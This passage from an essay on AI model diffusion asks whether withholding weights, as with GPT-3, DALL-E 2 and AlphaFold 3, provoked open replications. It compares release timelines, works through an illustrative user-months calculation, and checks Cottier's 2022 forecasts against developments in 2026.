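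The scores also don't measure whether people find a model useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), the industry analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite its scores. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic's fortune. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but the claim is a reasonable objection to counting R1 as a complete match for o1. If the analysts are right, the open models of 2026 have spread more usable capability than R1 did, although the measured lag has hardly changed.

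Many people also cannot run the best open-weight models themselves. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models from a year or less earlier. For someone who wants to use a model at home, without a hosting company that could refuse service, that lag is a better measure than the shorter one for the best open-weight models.

### Withheld models that nobody set out to copy

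Most accounts of this history start with the copies and trace each one back to the closed model it copied. They leave out withheld models that nobody copied, which makes copying look inevitable.

Google and DeepMind withheld three large language models between 2021 and 2022. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, Google's conversation model LaMDA had 137 billion, and Google's PaLM had 540 billion. Programmers wrote code that followed some of the published designs, but no group is known to have announced a project to train an equivalent and publish the weights. LaMDA is the most useful of the three for testing whether withholding a model out of caution provokes others to replicate it. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that ethical concerns were the main reason Google had not released LaMDA, and that her managers were genuinely worried about misuse.

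AI21's Jurassic-1, a closed model slightly larger than GPT-3, drew no announced replication either, although customers could use it through an API. Of these six withheld models (GPT-2, GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Gopher, LaMDA and PaLM), only OpenAI's two prompted groups to announce replication attempts. The list is too short and incomplete for estimating how often withholding leads to replication, but it shows that withholding does not reliably do so.

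Publicity is the most likely explanation for the difference, because few outsiders could try Google's models at the time. Anyone who wanted to build an open large model also had GPT-3 as a target already, so the later closed models may have added to resentment of closed models without prompting a new project.

PaLM's abilities still spread. Touvron and colleagues reported in February 2023 that the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, was competitive with PaLM, which Google had announced less than eleven months earlier. The LLaMA team was not trying to copy PaLM, but the leak gave the public a rough match for it in half the time the public had waited for OPT-175B.

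Developers also published large models when there was no withheld model to respond to, or no obvious one. Google released T5, with 11 billion parameters, in October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, which had less than a seventh as many. T5 was better at turning one text into another than at open-ended writing, and Google published it to support research on training methods. In January 2021 Google published a much larger model, the Switch Transformer. In 2023 a state-funded institute in the United Arab Emirates released Falcon, which helped to establish the country as a serious AI developer.

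Publishing a model's weights does not prevent replication, as Open-R1 showed. Counting replication projects therefore overstates the effect of withholding weights, since some people will want to rebuild any important model whose training they cannot inspect.

### Image generators and protein models

On 6 April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The company cited the danger of misuse, admitted users gradually from a waiting list and blocked sexual, violent and political images. On 22 August Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a similar model that ran on a home computer with a good graphics card. Users could remove its safety filter by changing the code. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse images, reported that offenders were using openly available image models to make such images.

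Stable Diffusion is the best case for the claim that withholding backfires. It came out only four and a half months after DALL-E 2, without OpenAI's controls, and people used it for some of the purposes that OpenAI had tried to prevent. It needed little computing power because it worked on a compressed version of each picture, and it may well have reached more people than DALL-E 2 would have if OpenAI had published it.

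OpenAI's restriction is hard to blame, however, because researchers in Munich and at the company Runway had published Stable Diffusion's basic method in December 2021, four months before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. They would probably have continued their work even if OpenAI had given its model away.

Stable Diffusion undercut OpenAI's caution about DALL-E 2, but that caution came too late to have prompted the model. OpenAI's earlier secrecy about its training data had more influence. A volunteer group called LAION began assembling an open collection of captioned pictures in 2021 because OpenAI had kept the data behind its previous image models private, and Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on LAION's data.

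In protein research, withholding a model clearly did provoke copies. In May 2024 Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published a paper in *Nature* on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. They offered researchers a limited web service but did not release the code or the weights, which Isomorphic Labs was using to develop medicines. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest, and DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months.

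Chai Discovery, a start-up partly funded by OpenAI, released a comparable model called Chai-1 in September. DeepMind kept its promise on 11 November, giving academics the code and letting them apply for the weights but excluding commercial use. Six days later, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published Boltz-1 with its weights and training code, under a licence that also allowed commercial use.

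Rebuilding AlphaFold 3 was much easier than rebuilding GPT-3. The main training data, a collection of measured protein structures, was already public, the *Nature* paper described the method in detail, and training took far less computing power. Boltz-1 spread the capability further than DeepMind's own release by reaching drug companies that the release excluded. But if DeepMind had published AlphaFold 3 in May with a licence as permissive as Boltz-1's, the same companies would have had it six months sooner. DeepMind also restricted the model mainly for commercial reasons, so AlphaFold 3 is weak evidence about what happens when a developer withholds a model to prevent harm.

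### How many more users a late copy needs

A late copy can spread a capability further than an immediate release only if it spreads enough afterward to offset the delay. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much is enough.

Suppose a developer publishes a model and 1,000 people use it for 36 months, for a total of 36,000 person-months. Now suppose the developer withholds the model and someone else publishes an equal one after 23 months, the interval between the GPT-3 paper and OPT-175B. To reach the same total in the remaining 13 months, the copy would need about 2,770 users (36,000 / 13), or about 2.8 times as many. If the copy arrived after four months, it would need 1,125 users over the remaining 32 months, or about 1.1 times as many.

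In general, over a period of T months, a copy that arrives L months late needs T / (T − L) times as many users. A longer period lowers this requirement. Over five years instead of three, the copy that arrives after 23 months needs about 1.6 times as many users.

The required multiple depends heavily on assuming a steady number of users. Few people could have run a model of GPT-3's size in 2020, and more could each year as hardware improved, so withholding a model early on prevents less use than a steady number would imply. But people also lose interest in a model as better ones appear, so a late copy may arrive when hardly anyone wants it. The table gives the required multiple over 36 months under each assumption.

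| Copy arrives after | Steady users | Users grow evenly from zero | Interest halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.1 | 1.01 | 1.3 |
| 14 months | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 23 months | 2.8 | 1.7 | 6.3 |

OPT-175B almost certainly did not spread capability further than releasing GPT-3 would have. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could obtain OPT-175B, subject to Meta's approval, whereas anyone could have downloaded GPT-3 if OpenAI had released it. BLOOM was open to everyone but came out even later than OPT-175B.

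A copy that arrives after only four months, as R1 did, could easily attract the few extra users needed to make up for the delay. In such cases, the calculation can't settle whether withholding spreads capability further, because the answer depends on which models would have existed otherwise. DeepSeek would very likely have released R1 even after an open release of o1. If so, R1's users should be counted in both scenarios, and releasing o1 would have given people a second open model.

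If OpenAI had released GPT-3's weights, people would probably have adapted the model, as they adapted LLaMA after it leaked. Comparing an efficient replication with the original model exactly as its developer built it is therefore misleading.

The calculation also leaves out people who use a closed model through an API. Including them in a count of people who benefit from a capability makes withholding look less restrictive than the table suggests. But most of them don't belong in a count of people who can misuse the capability without anyone being able to stop them.

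### What outlasts a closure

The calculation treats each model separately, but some people who respond to a model being withheld keep working afterwards. EleutherAI and LAION did, and in 2025 the makers of Boltz-1 released Boltz-2, which also estimates how strongly a drug binds to its target.

The datasets and tools that such groups make can help developers who had no part in the original dispute. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of data, software and smaller models makes it easier to build the large model. For example, Meta trained OPT-175B partly on data from the Pile, so EleutherAI's response to GPT-3 helped Meta produce its own.

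These lasting effects could outweigh a long initial delay. Suppose, again for illustration, that a group founded in response to a closure gets each later open model released one month earlier. Each user of those models gains one month of use, whereas each potential user of the withheld model lost 23 months. If all the models had equal numbers of users, the group would have to speed up 23 of them to make up for that loss. But far more people use open models now than could have used GPT-3 in 2020. If each later model has ten times as many users as the withheld model would have had, speeding up three is enough.

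Nobody has measured whether EleutherAI or any similar group sped up later models by as much as a month. In 2022, Cottier guessed that access to OPT-175B and BLOOM would advance the performance of applications built on language models by half a month, with a range of zero to two months. He expected no significant effect on language models' basic abilities, which depended more on computing power and skilled staff. He was 90% confident that the two models' published training code would speed up the leading developers' future models by no more than a month.

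Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have published the strongest open-weight models since 2023, could all pay experienced engineers and gather their own data, and none of them exists because of OpenAI's secrecy. EleutherAI's data and software probably saved them some effort, but they would very likely have continued without it. Open replications had the largest effect on researchers and small groups, for whom the Pile or LAION's collection was often the only data of its kind they could get.

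Withholding a model can also make other developers more cautious. AI21 Labs disagreed with OpenAI about the danger of GPT-2 but still followed its release schedule, out of "respect for our colleagues who have thought hard about these issues". Inspur, a Chinese company, adopted OpenAI's practice of offering a large model through an API. These developers might have published their weights if OpenAI had published its own. An estimate of how much capability spread because OpenAI closed GPT-3 should add EleutherAI's later work and subtract the models that other companies kept private after OpenAI's example, but nobody knows how to measure either.

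### Cottier's forecast after four years

Late in 2022 Cottier predicted that reactive diffusion would continue for at least five more years. He gave a 70% chance that at least one developer would remain able to match the leaders' results within a year and would want to spread what it built. He gave an 80% chance that poorer groups would remain frustrated enough to create demand for it.

Four years later, the public can still download models that match closed ones released less than a year earlier. The main exception was GPT-4, which took longer to match. Cottier mentioned Meta as a possible source of open models, and Meta filled that role until 2025, by which time Chinese companies were already overtaking it.

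The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours market competition, complains in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* that the leading American laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. The laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. The institute proposes granting it if they publish capable models on a regular schedule after independent tests.

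Cottier was therefore right that open models would keep coming, but reactive diffusion only partly explains why. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu had commercial, technical or patriotic reasons to publish, most of which would have remained if OpenAI and Anthropic had published too. His forecast that the three leading developers would on average become more closed, which he made with 70% confidence, has held up better. OpenAI disclosed far less about GPT-4 than it had about GPT-3. He was also 65% confident that Google would publish fewer of its best language models. Google now offers smaller open-weight models called Gemma but keeps its strongest Gemini models closed.

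Cottier thought it more likely than not that there would be much less reactive diffusion after those five years, for one of two reasons. The leaders might get so far ahead, and have such strong reasons not to publish, that nobody could replicate their models. Or the developers who could keep up might decide that publishing had become too dangerous.

There are some signs that the lead is widening. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that tighter American rules on rented chips and better defences against distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, compared with Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months. The nine-month figure is a projection, and Raschka's December figure of 93 days suggests the lead is not widening. Even a nine-month lag would satisfy Cottier's condition that a developer match the leaders within a year. It would become a serious obstacle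 only if the leaders' progress accelerated so much that a nine-month-old model was no longer useful.

The evidence that danger will stop developers from publishing models is also mixed. According to Axios, Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Zhipu took the risk seriously enough to delay publication for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that on 17 August, during the delay, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with cyber skills near the best available. Zhipu still published the weights, under the MIT licence, which places almost no limits on use. Meta, by contrast, has kept Muse Wonder closed, citing security among its reasons.

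Neither of Cottier's two endings covers a developer that can match the leaders and considers its model safe enough to publish, but keeps it closed to recover the cost of training. In late 2026 this outcome looks at least as likely as either ending, given the limits that Meta and Moonshot now place on large commercial operators.
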